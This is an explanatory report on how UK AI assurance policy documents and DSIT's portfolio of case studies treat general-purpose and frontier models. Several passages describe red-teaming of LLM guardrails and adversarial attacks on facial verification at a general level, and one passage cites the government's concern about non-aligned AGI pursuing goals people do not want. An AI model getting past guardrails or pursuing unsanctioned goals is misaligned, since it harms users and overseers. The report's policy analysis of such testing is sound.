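# How UK AI assurance policy documents treat general-purpose and frontier models

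## What is AI assurance, and which documents set UK policy on it?

AI assurance means checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves trust and telling other people what the check found. Since 2021 the UK government has tried to grow a market for these checks and the tools used to do them. Ministers want businesses and the public to have good reason to rely on the AI they use, and they want assurance to become an industry in its own right, as British cyber security has. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI, until 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute), tests the most capable AI models. Readers have to piece together what the government asks of the market, and what it leaves to the Institute, from a handful of policy documents.

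The idea of assurance comes from accountancy. A company writes its own accounts, and investors cannot check the books themselves, so they rely on the published opinion of an independent accountancy firm that has examined the records against accounting standards. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit that started the UK's assurance work, borrowed this structure for AI. The extended version of CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) lists five elements of assurance: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter that can be measured consistently, criteria to measure it against, evidence of sufficient quantity and quality, and a conclusion. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result.

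A developer can check its own system, but CDEI doubted that this would be enough in many cases, because a firm selling a product benefits from a favourable result. The government is therefore interested in third-party assurance, which is carried out by a firm or body independent of both the system's developer and its user.

*Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides assurance into three steps. The first is measuring, which means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how a system functions and what effects it might have. The second is evaluating the risks and impacts, for instance against benchmarks in a standard or a regulator's guidance. The third is communicating the results in an internal report, a public statement or perhaps one day a certificate. In one of the guide's examples, an outside auditor conducts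 a bias audit of a system that a company has trained in-house to sift job applicants. The auditor asks for data and access, measures whom the system lets through, and finds that candidates from one area pass more often. Because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, the auditor treats the pattern as a possible bias, reports it and helps the developers correct it.

The three steps aim at trustworthiness, which CDEI distinguished from trust. People may trust a system that does not deserve it and run risks they have not noticed, or distrust one that does deserve it and go without a good tool.

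The comparison with accounting is weakest on the criteria. Accountants work to standards that their profession accepts, but CDEI judged in 2021 that AI "auditing" had no such standards and was closer to an advisory service, which relies heavily on the auditor's own judgement. DSIT wrote in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) still describes technical standards for AI systems as under development, so by the government's own test, some of what UK firms sell as AI assurance is advice.

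### Models, systems and the frontier

DSIT's *Introduction* applies assurance to the training data, the model, the system, and the wider setting in which an organisation uses the system. An AI model is software that has learned from data, through machine learning, how to do certain tasks. An AI system is the product or tool through which people use one or more models. DSIT's examples, both from the American company OpenAI, are GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that used GPT-4 and made it accessible to people with no technical training.

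The difference matters because many systems can run on one model. A tutoring app, a legal research tool and a customer-service bot might all use GPT-4. An auditor who examines the tutoring app learns little about the bot, but a flaw in GPT-4 may affect all three.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. One example is GPT-4, a large language model, which is a kind of model that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Some writers use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing as "general-purpose model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so which models count as frontier changes. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

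A dangerous capability is a model ability that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction, and "existential risk" usually refers to the upper end of that range. People who test frontier models use "evaluation" to mean a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and much of that work falls under what DSIT calls measuring.

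A tool with one purpose is easier to check because its purpose determines the criteria. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) describes a form of bias audit that comes from research on discrimination. The tester submits two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compares the outcomes. Anyone who runs this test on a recruitment tool knows the inputs, what the result should be and who an error would harm. In another of DSIT's examples, a bank hires a consultancy to check, by formal mathematical methods, that a model for assessing mortgage applications meets key requirements. The consultancy can do this because the bank can specify those requirements.

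Nobody can write such a list for a model that drafts contracts, explains chemistry and produces software. CDEI recognised part of this problem in 2021, though it was writing about AI systems in general. It noted that performance testing shows whether a system meets its specified requirements, but not whether those requirements suit the use. A medical setting demands far higher accuracy than most others. Someone testing a general-purpose model before its release does not know where it will be used, while the firm that later builds it into a product does know but may have no access to the training data or the model's inner workings.

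Dangerous capabilities also pose a problem for assurance, much of which tests whether a system works as intended. A model that gives a competent answer to somebody planning a cyberattack is, in a narrow sense, working, and its competence is what makes it harmful. To find such an ability, a tester has to look for capabilities that no customer asked for and that the developer may not have planned.

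One option is to assess each product in its own context, without assessing the underlying model. This is close to the UK's general approach to AI, since DSIT holds that the risks depend on the context of application. It works well for the tutoring app, but is much less useful when the model's ability is itself hazardous, whichever product uses the model.

### The five documents

- 8 December 2021: CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). CDEI wrote a short version for decision makers and an extended one for readers who wanted the research behind it, and published a separate guide for practitioners. The purpose was to settle who should do what to build an assurance industry. CDEI's vision was of a thriving one within five years, which means by the end of 2026.
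- 7 June 2023: DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. CDEI, by then part of DSIT, developed this collection of case studies, at first with the trade association techUK. It is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or buys AI. The reason for it, according to CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023), was that firms willing to have their systems checked often did not know what techniques existed.
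- 12 February 2024: *Introduction to AI assurance*. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), which was CDEI under a new name, wrote this guide for DSIT as a first grounding for practitioners. It is meant to help organisations put into practice the five principles of the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision.
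- 6 November 2024: DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). This is a market study, and it speaks mainly to industry. RTA commissioned an economic analysis, a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT used the results to estimate the size of the market and to announce what it would do to enlarge it.
- 3 September 2025: *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. DSIT addressed this policy paper to assurance firms, their customers and the professional and standards bodies around them. It sets out how the UK government means to raise the quality and supply of independent assurance.

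None of the five documents is law, so ignoring them breaks no rule. The government's website classes two as guidance and the others as an independent report, research and analysis, and a policy paper. In February 2024 DSIT said that the UK had no statutory AI regulation, though older laws such as the UK GDPR (on personal data) and the Equality Act 2010 applied to AI systems. The 2023 white paper had left existing regulators to interpret its principles in their own sectors. The documents still matter because they show what the government wants the market to do and where it will spend money to help.

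The team behind them has changed its name and its place in government several times. The government set up CDEI in 2018, and CDEI began its assurance programme in 2020. On 6 February 2024, DSIT (2024) announced the team's new name, RTA, which was meant to highlight its role in helping organisations adopt technology responsibly. The DSIT minister Ian Murray (2025) later confirmed to Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name.

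RTA lasted less than a year. In January 2025 DSIT divided RTA's work, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The Government Digital Service took over work on the public sector's own use of AI, and a new AI Opportunities Unit took over the assurance programme. Murray gave the same account in October 2025.

*Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of July 2026, announced that DSIT would be abolished too and its functions would go to other ministries. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet does not mention assurance. *The fall of DSIT*, an article in the trade publication Verdict, reported that AI regulation would go to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department would be a natural place for assurance as well,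 but this is a guess. The assurance team was last confirmed to be in the AI Opportunities Unit. Until July 2026 the assurance programme and AISI answered to the same secretary of state, and it is unclear whether they still do.

### How to read them

One has to search the full text of each document to find where the government deals with frontier models and their risks, because summaries are a poor guide. For example, the *Introduction* has a box on assurance and frontier AI that its outline of contents omits. The search terms are "general-purpose", "foundation model", "large language model", "frontier", "advanced", "catastrophic", "existential", "dangerous capability" and the Institute's old and new names.

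A search hit alone doesn't show that a document discusses general-purpose or frontier models. In 2021 CDEI used "a general purpose group of technologies" to describe AI as a whole, and a search for "frontier" in the November 2024 study finds the name of Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the economic analysis. A search can also miss relevant passages. In 2025 DSIT wrote of "highly capable" and "transformative" AI, and neither phrase is among the search terms, so the passages around the hits need reading too.

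The treatment of a subject then falls into one of four categories:

- Absent: the document does not mention it.
- Background: it appears only as context. Existential risk has this place in the *Introduction*, where DSIT notes the debate about it and turns to more immediate concerns.
- In scope: the government makes it a task for assurance.
- Passed on: the government assigns it to another body, such as AISI.

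Reading the documents this way shows what the government published, but very little about why. If CDEI left a risk out in 2021, it may have considered the risk remote, seen it as another body's responsibility, or not thought of it. It also could not have passed work on to an institute that did not yet exist.

Officials may also have done work that they never published. In November 2024 DSIT promised that RTA and the Institute would collaborate on assurance research, and much of what two teams in one department share is never made public. Gaps in the portfolio call for the most caution. Since the first edition, DSIT has invited outside organisations to submit case studies. It endorses none of them, and it planned from the start to keep adding more. A gap is therefore better evidence of who submitted case studies than of what the government wanted.

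## Did the 2021 roadmap consider general-purpose models?

CDEI did not discuss general-purpose models in its 2021 roadmap. It was planning for AI systems that each have a known use, such as sifting CVs or supporting a medical diagnosis. It also left out dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk, although the government had written about catastrophic risk in its national AI strategy about three months earlier.

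### What the roadmap covers

CDEI thought that the UK already had the ingredients of an assurance industry, but that they were too fragmented to work well. It picked out six areas for attention:

- Demand: firms bought assurance mainly to protect their reputations. CDEI wanted them to ask for evidence on every risk for which they were accountable.
- The market: CDEI wanted a mix of large and small independent providers, because many firms lack the skills to check their own systems.
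- Standards: CDEI asked standards bodies to begin with how organisations manage AI and how to measure bias.
- Professionalisation: customers need to know whether an auditor is competent, so CDEI planned to explore accreditation with existing professional bodies.
- Regulation: regulators would turn their concerns about AI into requirements that an auditor can check.
- Independent research: academics would help to develop techniques and find new risks, and journalists and activists would add public scrutiny.

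The extended version also lists nine assurance techniques, which range from judgement to proof. Impact assessment is at the judgement end. In the Canadian government's version, a department answers 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation to find the impact level of an automated decision system. Formal verification, at the other end, is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. CDEI warned that it is ineffective when the requirement is ambiguous, so nobody can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Techniques in between include bias audits, compliance audits, certification and performance testing.

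The roadmap discusses bias throughout and cites Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work helped uncover racial and gender bias in AI services from companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Other examples come from medical devices, self-driving vehicles and finance, and CDEI also drew on its own projects in recruitment, policing and defence. A follow-up survey of industry had a similar focus, concentrating on finance, automated vehicles and recruitment, according to CDEI's *Research into AI assurance methods*.

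The extended version uses "general purpose" to describe a commercial tool for formal verification and, as noted above, AI as a whole, but not AI models like GPT. CDEI concluded that because AI is used in so many domains, an auditor needs to know the domain as well as the software. That is good advice when each domain has its own tools, but it leaves nobody to examine a model that many domains share.

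The roadmap's closest example to a language model was a chatbot that recommends content in a media app. CDEI presented it as low risk and wrote that a medical device would need far stricter assurance. This was a fair comparison of two products, but it doesn't show how strictly to assure a model that could power both.

The short version covers the same six areas and does not use the term "general purpose" for AI. In the roadmap, CDEI described the companion guide as a framework for matching the same range of techniques to different aspects of an AI system, and planned to update it as practice developed.

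### What the government knew by December 2021

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could draft text, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. In August 2021 a large group of researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation models" for models of this kind, and warned that a defect in one would carry over into the applications built on it. CDEI could therefore have known about general-purpose models and the main problem they pose for assurance. But when it published the roadmap in December 2021, the term was only four months old and the release of ChatGPT was almost a year away.

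Ministers had addressed catastrophic risk shortly before the roadmap, in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021). They promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and it is non-aligned if it pursues goals that people do not want. The government conceded that AGI might sound like science fiction, but said that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. It planned to focus first on existing systems. It also listed nearer dangers, including targeted misinformation and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and said that central government would treat "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue.

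The commitment to publish CDEI's roadmap is in the same chapter, two pages earlier. CDEI was already working on assurance before the Strategy. In April 2021 it argued for an assurance industry, citing its own review of bias in algorithmic decision-making as one reason. But the roadmap quotes the Strategy, and the minister's foreword presents the roadmap as a first step towards the Strategy's goals. The roadmap was therefore a response to the Strategy, but CDEI left out a risk that the government had named there.

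The omission seems less odd given that the Strategy treated the roadmap and long-term AI safety as separate tasks. Of the UK government's ten actions on governing AI, the second was to publish the roadmap and use it to build an assurance industry. The ninth was to assess long-term AI safety, which the Office for AI, the team in charge of overall AI policy, would coordinate across government. The tenth was to work with national security bodies, the defence sector and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. Ministers wanted the roadmap within three months, and listed the work on catastrophic risks among the actions for the next twelve months and beyond.

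So the government had already separated its work on the assurance market from its work on catastrophic risk before the AI Security Institute existed. If CDEI had included a sentence saying this, the roadmap would count as having passed the risk on to others in government. Without that sentence, an assurance firm that read only the roadmap would not have learned that anyone in government was working on catastrophic risk.

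### The five elements, worked through twice

The five elements that CDEI took from accounting (three parties, subject matter, criteria, evidence and conclusion) fit a tool with one job fairly well.

Suppose a retailer wants to buy software that sifts CVs for shop jobs. The developer is responsible for the software, an auditor examines it, and the retailer relies on the auditor's report, so there are three parties with distinct roles. CDEI required a subject matter that the auditor can identify and evaluate consistently, and the software's decisions to shortlist or reject people meet that condition. The criteria for judging those decisions can come from the jobs' requirements, which the retailer can state, and from the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. There has to be enough evidence, and it has to be relevant and reliable. An auditor could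 run several thousand past applications through the software and compare the shortlisting rates of different groups. The auditor might conclude that the software shortlists equally qualified men and women at similar rates when this retailer uses it for these jobs.

Even this case has difficulties, though the people involved know what they are arguing about. CDEI noted that researchers had proposed so many measures of bias that practitioners struggled to tell exactly what a given tool was measuring, and it thought a universal standard for fairness very unlikely. The auditor also needs data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, which firms may avoid collecting for privacy reasons.

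Now suppose that the auditor has to examine a general-purpose model before its developer releases it.

The developer and the auditor are easy to identify, but it is unclear who the third party is, because thousands of firms may build products on the model. CDEI held that justified trust ultimately depends on using the criteria of whoever relies on the assurance, or at least criteria they accept. A bank, a school and a games company are unlikely to agree on one set. CDEI did recognise part of this problem, observing that long chains of business customers make assurance much more complex, and that developers and the firms deploying their systems would each prefer the other to be accountable.

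The people with the most at stake may not be in the chain. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) describes affected individuals as citizens, consumers or employees who need to understand enough about the AI used in decisions affecting them to exercise their rights. Someone who loses their savings in a cyberattack planned with a model's help is not the subject of such a decision, and better information about the model would not have protected them.

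The subject matter is less of a problem, because an auditor can name a particular version of a model. But what that version can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what further training they give it, so two auditors could measure different things. They can avoid this by setting the conditions in advance, but the result then holds only for those conditions.

The criteria are a more serious problem, because a model without a set use has no list of requirements to test against. One criterion might apply to every use, for example that the model must not give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. But somebody would still have to decide how much help beyond what a textbook offers is substantial, and how much training to assume the person has. Those decisions depend on how much danger the public should accept. A developer and its customers are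 badly placed to judge that, and CDEI did not propose that anyone else do so.

The evidence fails for a related reason. Next year's job applications will look much like last year's, so an auditor can learn a good deal about how the software will behave by testing it on a sample of old ones. No comparable sample exists for a model that takes any request. If an auditor asks for help with a weapon in 500 different ways and gets nothing useful, the 501st way may still work. Failed attempts are therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, although a single success would prove that it has it. Judging whether an answer would work can also take specialist knowledge that few assurance firms have, some of which may be secret.

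An auditor could still conclude that particular testers, using particular methods over a set number of days, got no serious help with weapons from the model. That narrow finding is useful, but the bank or the school could not conclude from it that the model is trustworthy.

Assurance of a general-purpose model therefore does not meet CDEI's definitions of criteria and evidence, and it meets the other elements only in a weaker form. A defender of the framework could reply that the subject matter should be the developer's procedures rather than the model. CDEI recommended something like this for AI in general, noting that early sustainability certificates dealt with farming practices because inspectors can observe them more easily than farming's environmental effects. An auditor could similarly check whether a developer ran the safety tests it had promised and acted on the results. The criteria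 would be the developer's written commitments, and the evidence would be its records.

This is probably the best way for the market to apply the 2021 framework to general-purpose models. But a developer can follow its procedure faithfully and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the tests missed. This approach also depends on someone else having worked out what a good test is.

### Where CDEI's cautions apply anyway

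CDEI was frank about the limits of assurance, and several of its warnings suit general-purpose models better than the systems it was writing about.

CDEI's 2021 roadmap distinguished checks against a rule from the assessment of "more open ended risks", which requires judgement because no rule settles the matter. CDEI wrote that impact assessments exist partly because future harms can be uncertain and impossible to observe in advance. It also warned that if an assessor declares that a system will have no negative effects on society, others may take less care over unforeseen effects, and the assurance itself then adds to the danger. That warning is relevant to certifying frontier models as safe, but CDEI's example of an open-ended risk was whether a single decision by an AI system is fair.

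CDEI was also concerned about outside auditors' access to companies' models and data. It expected some companies to refuse access for fear of losing trade secrets, and it offered no solution beyond balancing auditors' need for access against companies' interest in confidentiality. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, since even the firms that build products on them may lack such access. The government returned to this issue in later documents.

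CDEI also wanted to borrow a practice from cyber security, where companies give outsiders a safe way to report flaws and sometimes pay them for it. This suits a search for unknown abilities fairly well, because outside researchers don't need a customer's specification before they start and may try things that neither the developer nor its auditor thought of.

To show that even mature assurance can fail, CDEI's roadmap noted that credit rating agencies gave their top rating to mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had ignored correlated risk, the chance that many loans would go bad together. CDEI did not apply this example to general-purpose models, but products that share a model also have correlated risks, so they could all fail at once even if each had passed an audit.

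The specific next steps CDEI asked for were standards on measuring bias and on management systems. The short version of the roadmap also called for assurance "across the range of AI risks", which could generously be read to include general-purpose models, but the phrase is too broad to give anyone a task. CDEI's cautions are useful to people who now test general-purpose models, but they don't show that CDEI had planned for such tests.

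### Why CDEI may have left them out

CDEI did not explain the omission, so any account of it is an inference. Four explanations are plausible, but they do not all explain the same parts of the omission.

The roadmap's date explains much of its treatment of general-purpose models. CDEI based the roadmap on literature reviews, interviews, workshops and pilot projects, which in 2021 would mostly have led it to the services then on sale. It found an established market for help with data protection and a newer one for checks on fairness and robustness. People working in that market do not seem to have noticed a gap in the roadmap. *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed it in August 2022 and picked out four themes for comment: justified trust, the role of research, developments in the assurance industry and convergence with international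 regulation. General-purpose models were not among them. All six authors worked at Holistic AI, which CDEI had named as an example of a firm selling risk assessments.

The roadmap's intended readership may explain its omission of catastrophic risk better than its date does, since the Strategy had already covered that risk in September. CDEI was writing for people who build, buy, sell or regulate AI products, and it expected most of them to want assurance so that they would know their systems worked. Chris Philp, the technology minister, likewise wrote in the foreword to CDEI's short version that assurance would show that AI systems "work as they are supposed to". Customers will pay to find out whether a product works, but they have much less reason to pay to learn about a danger that would mainly affect strangers. CDEI knew that commercial incentives could distort assurance in this way. It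 warned of "ethics washing", in which firms commission only the checks that make them look good, and it wanted clear requirements across the relevant risks as a remedy. It did not ask who would set such requirements for a risk that is not specific to any sector.

The government's approach to regulation had the same effect. Since 2018 it had held that existing regulators, each in its own sector, were best placed to deal with AI. In the Strategy, it defended this on the grounds that AI's risks are hard to separate from other risks, that the details always depend on the particular use, and that existing regulators can respond faster than a new regime. It also admitted that issues might fall between regulators, and promised to consider cross-sector rules. General-purpose models are a clear example, since many regulators will encounter products that use them but none is responsible for the model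 itself. CDEI designed assurance to support those regulators, so its plan had the same gap.

The Strategy's division of labour is the remaining explanation, and the most convincing one for the roadmap's omission of catastrophic risk. CDEI had a defined job, and the government had listed long-term safety as a job for others, so CDEI officials would have had little reason to write about it and might have seemed to be overstepping if they had. The Strategy did not assign general-purpose models to anybody, so their omission is better explained by the roadmap's date and the habit of regulating AI by use, which are sufficient reasons on their own.

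None of these explanations suggests carelessness, and a 2021 plan could reasonably have left the subject for a later edition. But DSIT did not replace the roadmap. Its web page for the portfolio of assurance techniques, in text written after CDEI changed its name in 2024, still directs readers who want to learn about assurance to the 2021 roadmap and its companion guide.

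## What kinds of model and risk do the portfolio's case studies cover?

Unlike the 2021 roadmap, the portfolio of AI assurance techniques contains a good deal about language models, but only as parts of products. Five of the 16 case studies sorted below concern chatbots and other applications built on a language model. None of the 16 describes a test of a general-purpose model on its own or a search for a dangerous capability. DSIT's search filters have no category for either, so a user would struggle to find such a case study even if the portfolio had one.

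### How the portfolio works

CDEI and techUK began collecting examples in 2022 through techUK's online form, *AI Assurance case studies*. The portfolio opened in June 2023 with 14 case studies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*. The first contributors included the oil company Shell, the chip maker Nvidia and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, according to Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. The portfolio had 72 case studies when Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, described an updated edition in *AI assurance techniques*. GOV.UK's index page, *Document type*, lists 75, three more than when Whittaker wrote.

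Organisations describe their own work in the case studies they submit. Most entries use the same headings, which cover the technique, its relation to the five principles of the 2023 white paper, its benefits and its limitations. The limitations are often the most informative part, because the rest tends to be promotional. Only two of the 16 entries report what a check on a particular system found. The others describe a method, a product or a company's routine.

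The government doesn't endorse any of this work, but readers can easily miss the disclaimer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, copies case studies from the portfolio into its own catalogue of AI tools. When the OECD announced the arrangement, it called the case studies "vetted use cases", which suggests a quality check that DSIT doesn't claim to have made.

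### What a user can search for

On the search page, users can filter the case studies by sector, business function, white paper principle, assurance technique, type of approach and "use case". The nine use cases are big data analytics, data-driven profiling, natural language processing and generation, image recognition and video processing, machine learning, deep learning, virtual agents, process automation and decision management, and robotics and autonomous vehicles.

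This list has no category for general-purpose or frontier models, and it mixes ways of building AI with ways of using it. GPT-4, for example, is built with machine learning, specifically deep learning, but it also generates language and can run a virtual agent. Someone looking for how firms check a model like that could reasonably try four of the nine filters. Each of the four also covers much simpler tools, such as a program that processes natural language to sort customer complaints.

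The eleven technique filters are mostly the techniques that CDEI set out in 2021, and they include neither red teaming nor capability evaluation. The closest filter is performance testing, which DSIT defines as assessment against "predetermined quantitative requirements or benchmarks". A capability evaluation can fit this definition if the tester puts a fixed set of questions to the model and counts the right answers. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses, fits badly because nobody has specified the failures in advance. DSIT's chart of techniques for each stage of a system's life has a column for "other ongoing testing", but DSIT doesn't explain what belongs there, and the search page has no matching filter.

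The portfolio does include some red teaming. *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* describes work that Advai, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, calls red teaming. Advai wanted to find out whether a fraudster could use fake or altered images to fool software that verifies people's identity from their faces. It also found that features such as beards and glasses skewed the results. No technique filter leads to this entry, so someone interested in red teaming would have to search for the term or open the case studies one by one.

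The filter for safety, security and robustness, one of the white paper's principles, doesn't narrow the search much either, because contributors put very different work under that heading. Enzai's *AI Policy Centre*, for example, describes a tool that helps a company keep its AI policies up to date.

DSIT's guidance page for the portfolio doesn't cover dangerous capabilities or refer users elsewhere for tests of them. It points users to the AI Standards Hub (a British project on technical standards), the OECD's catalogue and the Open Data Institute's programme on data quality and handling. It doesn't mention the AI Security Institute under its old or new name, although the page's wording dates from after the Institute opened. One sentence with a link would have been enough to refer users to the Institute.

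### Sixteen case studies, by model and risk

The table covers 16 of the 75 case studies (21%). Many concern more than one risk, so the table counts each under its main risk, which is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Main risk | Narrow system | Language model application | Tool for any AI system | General-purpose model itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Compliance and governance | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
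| Inaccurate or unsuitable output | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack and misuse (robustness) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Several risks equally | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dangerous capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

Half of the 16 case studies describe tools or procedures for AI systems of any kind. Four of these come from Enzai, which sells compliance software. Besides the policy library, Enzai offers a list of the models a company uses (*AI Model Inventory*), a tool for checking each model against chosen rules (*Compliance Assessment Tool*) and a dashboard of the results (*AI Governance Hub*). A bank that uses GPT-4 could enter it in the inventory and record whether its use of the model complies with the bank's policies. This would be worth doing, but it would add no new information about what GPT-4 can do.

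Holistic AI, which CDEI had named in 2021 as a seller of risk assessments, supplied two more case studies. *Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform* depends on clients to describe their own systems accurately, which the firm admits can be hard for people without technical training. *Audits* involves more testing and covers five risks: bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability. The firm defines efficacy risk as the chance that a system underperforms in its intended use. None of the five naturally covers dangerous capabilities, which are a problem because the model performs too well.

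Narrow tools have the clearest criteria. Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits* covers a New York City law that requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If 50% of men and 35% of women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.7, which is below the customary threshold of four-fifths, so Holistic AI would flag it. None of the five case studies on language models has such a definite legal test, and neither does facial recognition. The UK has no single law on facial recognition, so Anekanta AI's *Facial Recognition Privacy Impact Risk Assessment System* helps organisations work out which rules apply to them.

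Case studies outside the table seem to follow the same pattern. Mind Foundry's *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection* is about insurance claims, and Nvidia's *Explainable AI for credit risk management* is about lending. The Food Standards Agency wrote about a trial system for deciding which businesses to inspect first.

### How firms test products built on language models

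In December 2023 DSIT published Advai's *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Guardrails are limits on what a language model may say in a particular product. Advai attacks the model with inputs that might push it past those limits and uses the results to strengthen the guardrails. It developed the attacks against several models with different designs, so it expects the attacks to work on many other models. In that respect Advai comes closer to testing general-purpose models than most contributors do.

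But the client sets the limits, according to its own business, ethics and legal duties. If a retailer wanted its chatbot to discuss only refunds, Advai would test whether a customer could get it to discuss anything else. Advai would not have to find out how much the model could then help a criminal, which is what someone looking for dangerous capabilities most needs to know.

Advai acknowledges that new kinds of attack seem to appear every week, so the client has to keep paying for updates, and that there is no guarantee the guardrails will always work. The measures "simply skew the risk calculation in favour of deploying" the model, Advai writes. That may be good enough for a business weighing the occasional embarrassing reply against lower costs, but it is much less reassuring if one failure could help somebody kill a large number of people.

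The most detailed test is a bias audit by the assurance firm Resaro of a tool that helps teachers in Singapore write testimonials for their students. Universities and scholarship committees read these testimonials, so a biased one could harm a student. The client was the government agency GovTech and the tool is called Appraiser, according to GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*.

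Resaro ran the audit before the tool went into wider use, so it had no record of real requests and had to construct a sample. It generated testimonials for students with different achievements, activities and personal qualities, and varied their gender and race. It measured how positive and formal the language was, and sorted the adjectives into seven categories linked to gender stereotypes, such as leadership and concern for others. It then used regression analysis, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to check whether gender or race made a difference when the students were otherwise alike.

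The standard was the agency's requirements, backed by a test of statistical significance. Resaro doesn't give the result of the bias test in its entry, but it reports that the model made things up in a small proportion of testimonials and had trouble with local context. It also reports that changes to the product's design and guardrails then dealt with both problems. An auditor looking only for bias therefore found other faults, which is a good argument for having outsiders test a product.

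Resaro's list of limitations is directly relevant to general-purpose models. How much an auditor can find out depends on its access to the underlying model. The audit may also not reflect how teachers use the tool in practice, and a change to the foundation model requires a new audit. A client that rents its model from another company may have little say over when the model changes, so the audit could go out of date even if the product's own code stays the same.

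CarefulAI, another contributor, designed its *Prompt-LLM Improvement Method (PLIM)* with such changes in mind. Specialists in a field agree on a set of questions and acceptable answers, and at least three of them must approve each question. For a mental health service, the set would include phrases that suggest suicidal thoughts and the right responses to them. A firm can put the same questions to several models and repeat them whenever a model changes. CarefulAI says this reduces the number of trial interactions from tens of thousands to between 150 and 750.

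This is the closest any of the 16 comes to comparing models themselves. CarefulAI deliberately compares them only for one purpose, because it regards general benchmarks as close to meaningless for users and worries that they make people overconfident about particular models. Its own method is limited by the need to find enough willing specialists, and CarefulAI concedes that nobody yet understands well how the type of prompt affects a model's performance.

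The remaining two case studies on language models are narrower. FairNow, which sells software for overseeing AI, tests chatbots by taking realistic messages, adding details that suggest a person's race or gender, and comparing the replies. In the version republished by the OECD (OECD's *FairNow*), the company warns that slightly rewording a message can change the result, and states that the assessment is not designed to measure a chatbot's safety or security. ClearBank's *Safeguarding generative AI use cases in a regulated fintech banking API* describes how the bank checks its own assistants, which handle client enquiries and review policy documents. ClearBank looks for wrong answers, invented content and toxic language, and records which version of the base model was in use so that staff can trace a fault to a change of model.

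Advai and Resaro both worked to standards supplied by their clients. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, has warned that outside checks can give false assurance if auditors assess a company against its own goals, Computer Weekly reported. The danger is modest for a testimonial tool, since teachers and students would probably notice problems and complain. But a company using a model for customer service might never find out that the model could help with a weapon.

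### The case study on national security

The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* seems most likely to cover severe harm. Researchers there wrote a template, called a system card, for security services that buy AI from outside suppliers. The supplier and the customer together fill it in with evidence on legal compliance, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics, along with any red-teaming results. The researchers also propose contract terms that require suppliers to share information, and further checks once the system is in use.

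The system is judged against the requirements of the security service buying it. The main worry is that it might fail, prove insecure or break the law in a setting where mistakes have very serious consequences. The template's five subjects do not include the separate question of whether a hostile group could use the same model to plan an attack. A security service could add a capability evaluation under red teaming, but the template only covers the results of tests that have taken place, so others must decide whether a test is necessary and how to run it.

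The researchers admit that their approach needs a lot of staff and a wide range of expertise. They also expect some suppliers to be reluctant to tell the government everything relevant about their systems. If even the security services expect this problem, an ordinary company is likely to have more trouble finding out how its supplier tested a model.

### Why tests for severe harm may be missing

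Almost all of the 16 case studies are about whether an organisation's AI system suits its purpose and keeps the organisation within the law. The main exception is CarefulAI's mental health example, where a bad reply to a suicidal person could be fatal. Even in that example, the people at risk are users of the service, and the operator knows roughly what kind of conversation to prepare for.

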